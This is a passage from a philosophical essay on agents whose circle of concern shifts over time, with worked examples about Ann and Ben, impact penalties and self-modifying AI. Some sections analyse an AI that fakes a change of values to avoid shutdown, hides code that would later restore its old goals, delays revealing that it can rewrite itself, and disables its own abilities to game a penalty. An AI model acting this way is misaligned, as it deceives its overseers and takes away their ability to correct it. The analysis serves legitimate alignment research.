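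The commenter had in mind an agent that values only its own perceptions, but the narrowing agent has the same problem. Before the split, it gives the two copies weights of 1 and 1. The copy with the choice then learns which one it is, and its weights become 1 and 0. In Ann and Ben's world, the weights start at 1 and 0 and become 1 and 1. In both cases, the new weights are not a multiple of the old ones, and the earlier agent wants to keep the set of individuals who count from changing.

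However, freezing has opposite effects on the people left out. It protects the second copy and excludes Ben. Early freezing makes an agent permanently generous if its circle of concern was going to shrink, and permanently narrow if it was going to grow. So we can't tell whether outsiders should welcome an agent protecting its values just from knowing that it would.

Dai thought an AI with narrowing values would keep a static copy of the values it had at the time. A person in this position might instead decide the narrowing was a mistake and "rewind" their values to an earlier point. Rewinding past the first observation would make them unselfish. Dai also considered keeping the shifting values, perhaps because we'd rather not make decisions in too alien a way. He didn't know which option was right.

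Rewinding an updating agent to an earlier time wouldn't make it count everyone. If the agent in Ann's world went back from period 1 to period 0, it would stop counting Ben. If it went back a century, it would count mostly people who are now dead. Counting everyone would require a different rule, such as Dai's original function U.

Another commenter objected that ordinary selfishness doesn't have to shift, because an agent can have the fixed goal of promoting one individual's welfare. The agent needs only a pointer to that individual, not a full description. The commenter compared this to a number in a computer's memory that gives a position in a file, which leads to the same data while it stays on that computer but to different data on a computer with different files. "Whoever is alive now" is also a pointer, and the people it picks out depend on when the agent uses it. Replacing "now" with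 the date T₀ makes it pick out the same people whenever it is used.

### A robot that disables itself

Stuart_Armstrong, whose "simple hack" had failed about ten years earlier, described a stranger case in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, involving impact penalties, which designers can use to discourage a machine from having large side effects. In this version, the machine loses points whenever it changes how well it could pursue some other goal. One way to measure the change is to compare the situation after each step with what would have happened had the machine done nothing on that step. This baseline moves forward with every step, much as the updating agent draws up a new list at every decision.

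In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty depends on how well it could reach a red one. Suppose the blue button is worth 200 points and the red one 100, and every step of delay reduces these values by 10%. (Armstrong gives the distances but leaves the values as letters.)

The blue button is eight steps away, so reaching it is worth 86.1 points. The red button starts seven steps away, so the ability to reach it is worth 47.8. The direct route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red one, which raises the value of that ability to 72.9 before it falls back. The robot loses about 50.1 points for the rise and fall together, leaving a total of 36.0. A 46-step detour that stays away from the red button scores far worse, because it changes the robot's distance from that button even more and delays the reward.

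But suppose the robot can disable its own ability to move south for 40 turns. The red button is to the south, so disabling this ability puts it effectively 43 steps away. The robot incurs a single penalty of about 47 points and can then take the direct route without another. Its total is 39.3 points, so it would give up as much as 3.3 points for the chance to do this.

Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would accept a loss to restrict its later choices. The robot meets this definition, but unlike the updating agent, it does not object to what its later self would do. The later robot would not have gone south even if it could. Removing that option changes only what the robot could have done, which is what the penalty measures.

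Armstrong (2020), in *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, showed that the robot wants to disable itself because the penalty depends on which actions are available to it, not because the baseline moves. The robot would also want to disable itself if the baseline were fixed at the start. If the penalty depended only on the robot's present state and the previous one, it would be an ordinary reward function, and the robot would have no reason to restrict itself even though the baseline moved at every step.

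Similarly, an agent whose list of people changes doesn't necessarily want to freeze it. Mitchell_Porter's agent is content for its list to change with every birth. Only Dai's agent wants to prevent such changes, because it scores every later period by today's list.

The dependence on available actions has a closer parallel in necessitarianism, because a necessitarian agent ignores Ben only while it can prevent his birth. If it lost that power in period 0, it would immediately have to count him and share equally, and Ann's total would be 11.55. If it keeps the power until he is born, it can rush goods to Ann first, which brings her total to 12.25. So, like the robot, it has a reason to manage its own abilities to influence a score, in this case by keeping the power even if preventing the birth would use too many resources to be worthwhile.

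Armstrong added that his result depends partly on how we describe the robot. We could treat "can't go south" as a fact about its state and leave its list of actions unchanged. The robot would then technically be time-consistent but would still disable itself.

### Values that other agents can see

Strategic changes need a different setting, in which someone else has power over the agent and can tell what it values. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) begins with a short story about a machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in existence. When it reaches roughly human intelligence, its programmers start to fear it. They also hope it will make them rich and famous, so they ask it what would reassure them.

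The machine considers promising to look after the programmers. But it would break the promise once it no longer feared being turned off, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give half the weight to paperclips and half to the programmers' desires, because it expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Later it sees that anyone whose welfare it doesn't count also has reason to fear it, and it changes the weights to one third each for paperclips, the programmers' welfare and the flourishing of humanity.

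Miller and colleagues argue that the machine must change its utility function, not just its other behaviour, to get the response it wants from the programmers, because they are responding to the function itself. The old function should already recommend whatever behaviour produces more paperclips, and in this case that behaviour includes changing the function. Such a change normally makes sense only if the agent cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly observe its values. An agent far more powerful than everyone else doesn't need to care how they treat it, so it would probably keep its original function.

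Derek Parfit's example of a hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if the man will pay on arrival. Once they reach town, a purely selfish man has nothing to gain by paying. If the driver can see this in advance, he will drive on. The man would therefore do better, by his own selfish standard, if he became someone who pays what he has promised.

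*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, an online essay, applies this to parents. Natural selection favours minds that put their children ahead of themselves to some extent, so most parents who exist to make the choice already have such minds, without anyone having had to choose the disposition. The builders of a machine could apply a similar filter by switching the machine on only after satisfying themselves about whom it would serve.

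Strategic changes to its values don't always make an agent kinder. In another example from Miller and colleagues, two agents must agree on how to divide $100, or both get nothing. If one gives itself an enormous aversion to receiving less than $80, the other will probably let it have $80. If both do this, neither gets anything. A machine that served only Ann might use the same method against Ben's representatives.

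### If Ben has friends

Whether power over the updating agent gives it a reason to include Ben depends on when people have that power. If Ben or his friends could wreck the machine in period 1, a frozen agent could feed Ben to prevent this. It would do so for Ann's sake, without needing to count him.

The agent's values matter if other people's power over it ends before it is due to do what they want. Suppose Ann's neighbours want Ben to be fed. They can shut the machine down at the end of period 0, which would destroy everything it has saved, but they will have no power over it in period 1. If they see that it has frozen its list with only Ann on it, they will know that Ben will get nothing, so they will shut it down. The frozen agent can then do no better than give Ann all 100 units in period 0, for a welfare of 10. Freezing the list would therefore make Ann worse off, because an updating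 agent would have brought her total to 12.25, provided that the neighbours left it alone.

But the agent can do better than either of these by adopting a fixed utility function that gives Ann a weight of 1 and Ben a weight of about 0.71, starting before he is born. Its best plan is then to give Ann 40 units in each period and Ben 20. Both versions of the updating agent would prefer this split but can't reach it without commitment. Ann's total utility is 12.65, and Ben gets more than the 16.7 units the updating agent would give him.

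In general, if the new function guarantees Ben b units, Ann's best total is

√(2 × (100 − b)).

This is more than 12.25 as long as b is less than 25. Any guarantee between 16.7 and 25 units is therefore better for both of them than continued updating. If the neighbours insisted on a third of the goods for Ben, Ann's total would be 11.55. The agent would still agree if the only alternative were a shutdown, which would leave Ann with 10.

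| What the agent does in period 0 | What the neighbours do | Ann's total welfare | Ben's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezes its list with only Ann on it | Shut it down | 10 | 0 |
| Keeps updating | Leave it alone | 12.25 | 16.7 |
| Adopts a fixed weight of 0.71 for Ben | Leave it alone | 12.65 | 20 |
| Adopts a fixed weight of 1 for Ben | Leave it alone | 11.55 | 33.3 |

The neighbours would be unwise to leave an updating agent alone if it could still rewrite itself, because once their power ended, it would have good reason to freeze its list before Ben was born. Miller and colleagues describe a similar loss of trust when an agent can make itself honest and doesn't. They compare this to a spell that forces someone to tell the truth on a first date or at a criminal trial. If everyone knew you could cast it on yourself and you didn't, they would be suspicious. To be trusted in Ann's world,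 the agent would have to give up the ability to rewrite itself or adopt a weight for Ben that the neighbours could check.

### Pretending to have changed

One objection is that the agent only needs to appear to have changed. Ann would do best, getting the full 14.14, if the neighbours believed that the machine counted Ben when it actually counted only her.

Miller and colleagues agree that successful deception would be better for the agent than a real change. Their paperclip machine considers it, but decides that the programmers would be too likely to find out. In Ann's world we can work out how likely is too likely. Let d be the probability that the neighbours discover the deception and shut the machine down. The agent gives Ann some of the goods now and saves the rest, which she will get with probability 1 − d, so her best expected total is

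10 × √(1 + (1 − d)²).

When d is about 22.5%, this equals the 12.65 from the weight of 0.71. The agent would rather pretend if d is lower and change if it is higher. The neighbours know about the temptation to pretend, so they will look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues therefore expect many machines to make their code easier for others to read. They also point out that a machine reveals something about its values whenever it acts, unless it gives up something to hide them.

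This answers the objection only if observers are good enough at reading values. A machine much more intelligent than its neighbours might keep d well below 22.5%, and the objection succeeds for that machine.

A subtler version of the objection is that the agent could keep its values and act at each moment as if it had the new ones. Bostrom suggests this for agents that treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will do. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so is evidence that the others will too, but he thinks it might get an equivalent result by acting altruistically without changing its goal. In Ann's world, the agent would have to keep acting this way in period 1, when an agent that counts only Ann has nothing more to gain by feeding Ben. It would stop unless something held it to the policy. If something did, the neighbours could rely on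 that as well as they could on a change of values.

A machine could also sincerely change its values but hide a program that would later restore the old ones. In the story, the paperclip machine worries that its earlier self did this and searches its own code, because it no longer wants to care only about paperclips. Miller and colleagues note that this risk makes a change less valuable, since others will trust it less and the machine has to use resources to guard against a reversal.

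Even an honest change of values can harm the goal it was meant to serve. Miller and colleagues describe a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance in which both come to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new standard, the extra thumbtacks would make up for the loss of every paperclip, so they agree, and the original paperclip maximiser ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips.

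Ann's agent could stop looking after her interests in the same way, through a series of bargains. It could protect her by refusing any later change that was worse by its original standard. But this would make it harder for Ben's friends to trust the agent, because they would know it still judged changes by Ann's interests.

### Predicting the updating agent

The rewrite Dai predicted is a preserving change, and it helps Ann even if nobody finds out about it. Giving Ben a weight of 0.71 is a strategic change, which helps Ann only because the neighbours can see it.

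The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that an agent with time-inconsistent preferences would, in a sense, regard its future selves as other agents. According to *Aggregating utility across time*, a blog post on decision theory, the most popular view is that an agent should treat its future self like a different agent. Freezing the list could then count as influencing another agent. But the agent chooses its successor's values, so it doesn't need to convince the successor of anything.

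For an agent that nobody can threaten, we mainly need to know when it will first be able to freeze its list. For a weaker agent, we also need to know who has power over it, when they have it, what they want for newcomers, and how well they can read its values.

Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that a machine with a plausible but uncertain chance of defeating humanity has less reason to choose conflict over cooperation than a very powerful machine does. In Ann's world, an agent unsure whether it could resist the neighbours would be more likely to accommodate Ben.

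A weak agent may also put off the rewrite. Miller and Yampolskiy note that a machine still under human control might temporarily keep its inconsistent preferences to avoid revealing that it can modify itself. An updating agent would have to weigh the risk of being shut down against the loss from any births while it waited. If it waited, an observer might see it serving each newcomer and wrongly conclude that it did not want to change its values.

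Forbidding the agent to rewrite itself wouldn't make it much easier to predict. Omohundro thought that a capable machine would treat any such barrier, even a built-in revulsion to changing its own code, as a problem to solve. It might build a separate agent to do what it couldn't do itself. In period 0, the updating agent could build a machine that served only Ann and give it the 100 units, without changing its own rule of counting whoever is alive.

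## Does rationality require an agent to protect its present values?

An updating agent could freeze its list, put goods in trust for Ann or build a second machine that served only her. In each case, it would use its power in period 0 to settle what happens in period 1, regardless of what its later self would have wanted. Wei Dai's argument assumes that a rational agent would do this if it could. Some philosophers deny that an agent makes a mistake by giving up its goals, and others think that it owes its later self some consideration.

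### A goal that is gone before it fails

Omohundro and Bostrom both argued that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals, because an agent that keeps a goal is more likely to achieve it. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject this. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The usual argument for preserving goals relies on means-rationality alone, since its defenders want it to cover any goal, however strange. Southan and colleagues think means-rationality can't support it:

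1. Means-rationality forbids an agent to neglect the means it needs for a goal it has.
2. An agent that gives up a goal will miss the target, but only after giving it up.
3. By then the target is not its goal, so missing it is no failure to pursue a goal the agent has.
4. So at no moment does the agent break the rule.

Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she gives up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a friend's cake. Nobody offers her any on Monday night, so she misses nothing then. She misses some cake on Tuesday, but by then eating it is no longer her goal.

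A common way of stating the means-end rule makes this look quite natural. Suppose a traveller intends to catch a flight and believes that she must leave by six to catch it, but does not intend to leave by six. On the "wide-scope" reading, the rule forbids only this combination of attitudes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, she can resolve the conflict by forming the intention to leave, dropping the trip, or ceasing to believe that she has to leave by six. Critics object that giving up the belief looks less rational than the other two options. But dropping the trip does restore coherence, much as Ronya's change of heart does.

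But the wide-scope rule specifies only which combinations of attitudes are coherent. A traveller who still wants to be in Lisbon tomorrow has a reason to prefer one coherent combination to another, so the rule doesn't settle the question.

### Choosing while the goal is still there

An obvious reply is that Ronya still has the goal on Monday, when she decides. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. It matters here because the updating agent also decides in advance, while it still has its present ranking, whether to prevent a shift it foresees. They grant that an agent normally breaks the rule if it ensures now that it will later lack the means it needs. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent won't have the goal at the moment of failure.

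The best answer came in an online discussion of the paper under the same title, *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. A commenter adapted one of the paper's examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The commenter argued that she makes her mistake when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and pressing the button is a necessary means to getting one. An agent is means-irrational if it neglects a necessary means to its goal, which it can do long before the bad result arrives.

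This seems right, and the exception would also excuse too much. Suppose a woman wants her daughter to inherit her house and knows that it will go to someone else unless she signs a will, but she never signs it. The house goes to the wrong person only after her death, when she presumably has no goals. If a failure counts only against someone who still has the goal, she made no mistake, which is hard to believe.

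MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, had long before accepted the main premise of the timing argument, that a value can justify something only while an agent has it, and drawn the opposite conclusion. A value I held yesterday can't justify the values I have today, but it could justify my trying yesterday to keep it, because I still had it then. He concludes that an agent must keep its values if keeping them best serves those values, must change them if changing them does, and may do either if it makes no difference. He thinks a change serves an agent's current values mainly when other people will respond to it. If an agent's values affect only its own acts, it should keep them.

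Under MacIntosh's rule, the period-0 agent ought to freeze its list, because doing so raises Ann's total from 12.25 to 14.14. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to reach a similar but weaker result. He finds that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its basic desires, even if those desires are picked at random.

Southan resisted some of this in the discussion. One commenter, Petr, restated Ronya's goal as minimising the number of times she is offered cake and doesn't eat it. Petr argued that she should keep the goal, because dropping it leads to one such occasion and keeping it leads to none. Southan answered that the count is zero either way, because Tuesday's refusal is a failure by "the goal" but not by "her goal". In Southan's view, Ronya could use her present goal to evaluate the future and still treat the failure as irrelevant, because she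 will no longer have the goal then.

It is hard to build an agent around this idea. Suppose the period-0 agent's score left out everything that happened after its list changed, successes as well as failures. If the agent kept updating its list, only Ann's welfare in period 0 would count, so it would give her all 100 units at once and score 10. If it froze its list, period 1 would count again and it would score 14.14, so it would have more reason to freeze than before. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that instead scores each moment by its goal at that moment will want to give itself very easy goals, as the hedonistic chess player did. Southan said that he was not assuming such scoring, only claiming that abandoning a goal leaves nothing dissatisfied.

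Another commenter, Seth Herd, thought the disagreement was really about what it means to have a goal. If a goal works like a desire, it pushes the agent towards whatever the agent expects will achieve the goal, and so away from deciding to drop it. Something that doesn't do this hardly seems to be a goal. Southan agreed that this was the issue he needed to say more about, and that "timing problem" was not the best name for his argument.

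Dai's definition answers the question for the updating agent, because the ranking that determines its choice in period 0 already covers what happens to Ann later. The agent freezes its list if freezing scores higher, whether or not we would call it irrational for doing otherwise. Southan said that keeping a goal is usually rational, and that he was not predicting what any agent would do. So even a sound timing argument would not show that the agent keeps updating, only that it would not be irrational to do so.

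### Rules for a moment and rules for a lifetime

Southan and colleagues infer that the agent doesn't go wrong at all because there is no moment at which it goes wrong. Not everyone would accept this inference. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that a person can be irrational over a stretch of time without being irrational at any moment in it. A woman who never gets round to saving for retirement may be an example, since her indulgences together ruin her even though no single one does.

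Brian Hedden has defended the opposite view, time-slice rationality, which holds that all basic requirements of rationality concern how an agent's attitudes and choices fit together at one time. The main argument for it is that rationality is about doing what makes sense from the agent's own perspective, and what the agent wanted last week is not part of its perspective now, except as something it may remember.

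Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, asks why we so readily feel that there are diachronic norms, or rules of rationality that apply across time, if there are none. Suppose someone pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back. They end up with the same banana and ten cents less. This looks foolish, yet each swap may have fitted what they wanted at the time.

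He compares two game shows. In both, a contestant puts a $50 voucher into one of two boxes and then chooses which box to take home. In the first show, she knows that one box holds a beach holiday and the other a skiing holiday. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in that box. Then she changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. In the second show, she doesn't know which box holds the holiday she wants, but the odds are five to one in favour of box B. She puts the voucher there, learns that the holiday is in box A, and takes that box instead.

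Both contestants end up with $50 less than they could have had with the same holiday, yet most of us think the first was silly and the second merely unlucky. Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves, partly because others prefer teammates whose wishes are stable. The first contestant could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach holiday, but the second could not have hidden her bad luck. If the first contestant cares about her story, as nearly everyone does, she may have acted against something she wanted at that very moment. A rule about single moments would then be enough to explain what seems wrong with her choice.

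An updating agent that saved 50 units for Ann and then gave half of them to Ben would look similarly fickle, but it needn't want to tell a good story about itself. Doody warns that we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about imaginary agents with unusually narrow concerns, and the updating agent is one of them.

The case for freezing is compatible with time-slice rationality, which denies that an agent must stay consistent over the years, because the case doesn't rely on a rule across time. Freezing in period 0 and feeding Ben in period 1 are each rational given whom the agent counts at the time. The earlier agent may bind the later one simply because it acts first.

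### Reasons that the later self will have

Thomas Nagel thought this attitude to one's own future was a mistake. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he attacked the theory that a person's reasons for acting are whatever desires they have at the time. According to MacIntosh, Nagel objected that the theory allows someone to prepare today for something they know they will have reason not to do tomorrow, and gives them no reason to prepare for something they don't want yet but know they will want. Nagel regarded this as treating one's future self as less real than one's present self. He concluded that genuine reasons are timeless, so if I will have a reason next year, I have a reason now to prepare for it.

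In Ann's world, Nagel's view implies that Ben's hunger in period 1 is already a reason in period 0 to save something for him. An agent that accepted this view would save 33.3 units for Ben before he was born, as Mitchell_Porter's agent does, so it would no longer count only presently living people. The updating agent can't act on its later self's reasons and keep its own rule, because the most important of those reasons is Ben's hunger.

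MacIntosh defends the desire theory against Nagel. He thinks that demanding more prudence would disrespect a person's present self now and their future self later. He also argues that a rational agent's earlier and later values will seldom clash badly, because the earlier ones determine which new ones it may acquire. An updating agent that can rewrite itself would avoid the clash, but only because its earlier self would have ensured that its later self never came to count Ben.

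Richard Pettigrew takes a position between these in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He argues that someone whose values will change should choose by a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. Suppose the agent in Ann's world gives its period-0 and period-1 selves equal weight, and both consider Ann's whole life. Both selves count Ann, but only one counts Ben, so Ben gets half of Ann's weight. The best plan then gives Ann 44.4 units in each period and Ben 11.1, which brings Ann's total to 13.33.

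In period 1, the agent will agree with this plan if it still gives its past self an equal share, so it would have nothing to gain by freezing its values. If each self gives itself extra weight, Ben's weight will rise when he is born, and the conflict will return in a milder form. Over longer periods, equal weights would also have the odd effect of favoring people who live longer. Each person's weight would be proportional to the number of selves that counted them, so a unit of welfare would count three times as much for someone who lived to ninety as for someone who died at thirty.

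### Keeping to a plan without being bound

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice as an alternative to naive planning, sophisticated planning and commitment. A resolute agent carries out its plan because it made that plan, even if it would now prefer to do something else and is free to do so.

A resolute updating agent would not need to rewrite its values. In period 0 it would plan to give Ann 50 units in each period. In period 1 it would count Ben as fully as Ann, but it would still behave exactly as a frozen agent does, giving her all 50 remaining units and leaving Ben to starve.

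It isn't clear why the later self should go along with this. It can now affect only welfare in period 1. If we score it by that alone, it gets 7.07 by keeping to the plan and would get 10 by sharing the 50 units equally. A reputation for breaking plans would also have served it better. If its predecessor had expected it to share, it would have inherited only 33.3 units but scored 8.16.

Resolution is much easier to defend when the later self also gains from the plan. Once Parfit's hitchhiker is safely in town, he would rather not pay the driver, but he is there only because the driver expected him to pay. A defender of time-slice rationality would answer that he is now in town whether or not he pays, so he only has to decide what to do with the money. This dispute is still open, and it matters for the updating agent because its earlier and later selves might agree on a plan that leaves both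 better off.

### Treating future selves as slaves

The idea of such an agreement came up in an online exchange about pre-rationality, another of Robin Hanson's proposals. Pre-rationality is roughly the condition that an agent's starting beliefs should fit with what it thinks about how it came to have them. Hanson said that conflicts between preferences are "unfortunate, but hardly irrational". Two people can want different things without either being irrational, and he saw no reason to be stricter about one person who wants different things at different times.

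Someone replied that if people could easily bind their future selves, and had no direct objection to doing so, it would be irrational to let those selves have different preferences. Hanson answered that anyone who owned a slave and could easily mould the slave's preferences would want them to match their own, and he asked whether we should treat our future selves as our slaves.

The slavery analogy doesn't prove much. Another participant pointed out that a slave owner would also want to keep a slave from dying of neglect, and nobody concludes from this that we should neglect our future selves. The same participant suggested a better analogy, with a friend. If you could easily make a friend share all your preferences, you might well choose not to, and no one would call you irrational. Arguably, it is no more irrational to let your future self's preferences differ from yours.

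One possible answer is that the change would hurt the friend according to preferences that he already has, whereas the future self doesn't exist yet. Hanson can't accept this answer, because he thinks that the preferences of nonexistent people matter. The updating agent can accept it without difficulty. It leaves out its later self for the same reason that it leaves out Ben. (The parallel has limits. The friend is a person with interests of his own, while the later agent may have no welfare at all, and the ones who win or lose by its preferences are Ann and Ben.)

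One participant in the exchange also made a more practical argument, that caring about your future selves can't justify leaving your preferences and theirs in conflict, because you and they should all do better if everyone were bound to some set of compromise preferences.

### What a compromise would give Ben

Such a compromise exists in Ann's world. We can still score the earlier self by Ann's welfare in both periods, and the later self by Ann's and Ben's welfare in period 1.

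| Plan | Ann, period 0 | Ann, period 1 | Ben, period 1 | Earlier self's score | Later self's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 12.25 | 8.16 |
| Even spread for Ann | 40 | 40 | 20 | 12.65 | 10.80 |
| Compromise | 22.8 | 66.0 | 11.2 | 12.90 | 11.47 |
| Free freezing | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.14 | 7.07 |

Both selves prefer the compromise to having no commitment, and also to the even spread.

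A compromise can add the two selves' scores, giving the earlier self's a weight of 1 and the later self's a weight of r. Ann's welfare in period 0 then gets a weight of 1, because only the earlier self counts it. Her welfare in period 1 gets 1 + r, because both selves count it, and Ben's welfare gets r, because only the later self counts it. The goods again divide in proportion to the squares of the weights. With r = 0.7, as in the table, the shares are 1 to 2.89 to 0.49, in that order.

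The two selves agree most easily on feeding Ann in period 1, and they do it by giving up goods that only one of them cares about. As a result, Ben gets 11.2 units under the compromise, compared with 16.7 with no deal. A higher r would help him, but he only gets back to 16.7 units when r reaches 1, and by then the earlier self's score has fallen to 12.25, so it gains nothing from the deal. Any compromise of this kind that benefits the earlier self therefore leaves Ben worse off than no deal.

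This result depends on the later self's indifference to the past. Dai's formula adds up people's utilities over the whole history of the world, so one could equally say that the period-1 agent counts what Ann had in period 0. The agent would make the same choices in period 1, because it can't change the past, but it would accept different bargains. Without a deal it would score 16.33, and the compromise in the table would give it only 16.25, so it would refuse. The best deals would then give Ann the same amount in each period and Ben between 7.4 and 25 units. Ben could gain or lose, depending on which self bargained harder.

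The earlier self has little reason to bargain. If it can freeze its list without using any of its 100 units, it gets 14.14, more than it would get from any compromise that helps the later self. It would prefer the 12.90 from the compromise only if freezing used more than about 16.8 units, or if it couldn't freeze the list.

The agent also needs some way to hold its later self to a compromise. After giving Ann 22.8 units, it enters period 1 with 77.2 and would then rather split them equally. That would raise the later self's score from 11.47 to 12.43 but cut Ann's total to 10.99, below the 12.25 she gets without a deal. So the earlier self should risk the compromise only if it is at least 66% sure that its successor will keep to it. A resolute successor would keep to it, and would have a better reason to do so than in the 50-unit plan, because it does much better under the compromise than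 it would have done if its predecessor had distrusted it.

If Ann and Ben bargained themselves, the result would be different. Neither would accept less than they get with no deal, so Ben would have at least 16.7 units, and the plan that gives him 20 and Ann 40 in each period would suit them both. The agent's two selves can agree to give Ben less because the earlier one doesn't count him and the later one will give up some of his welfare if Ann gains enough.
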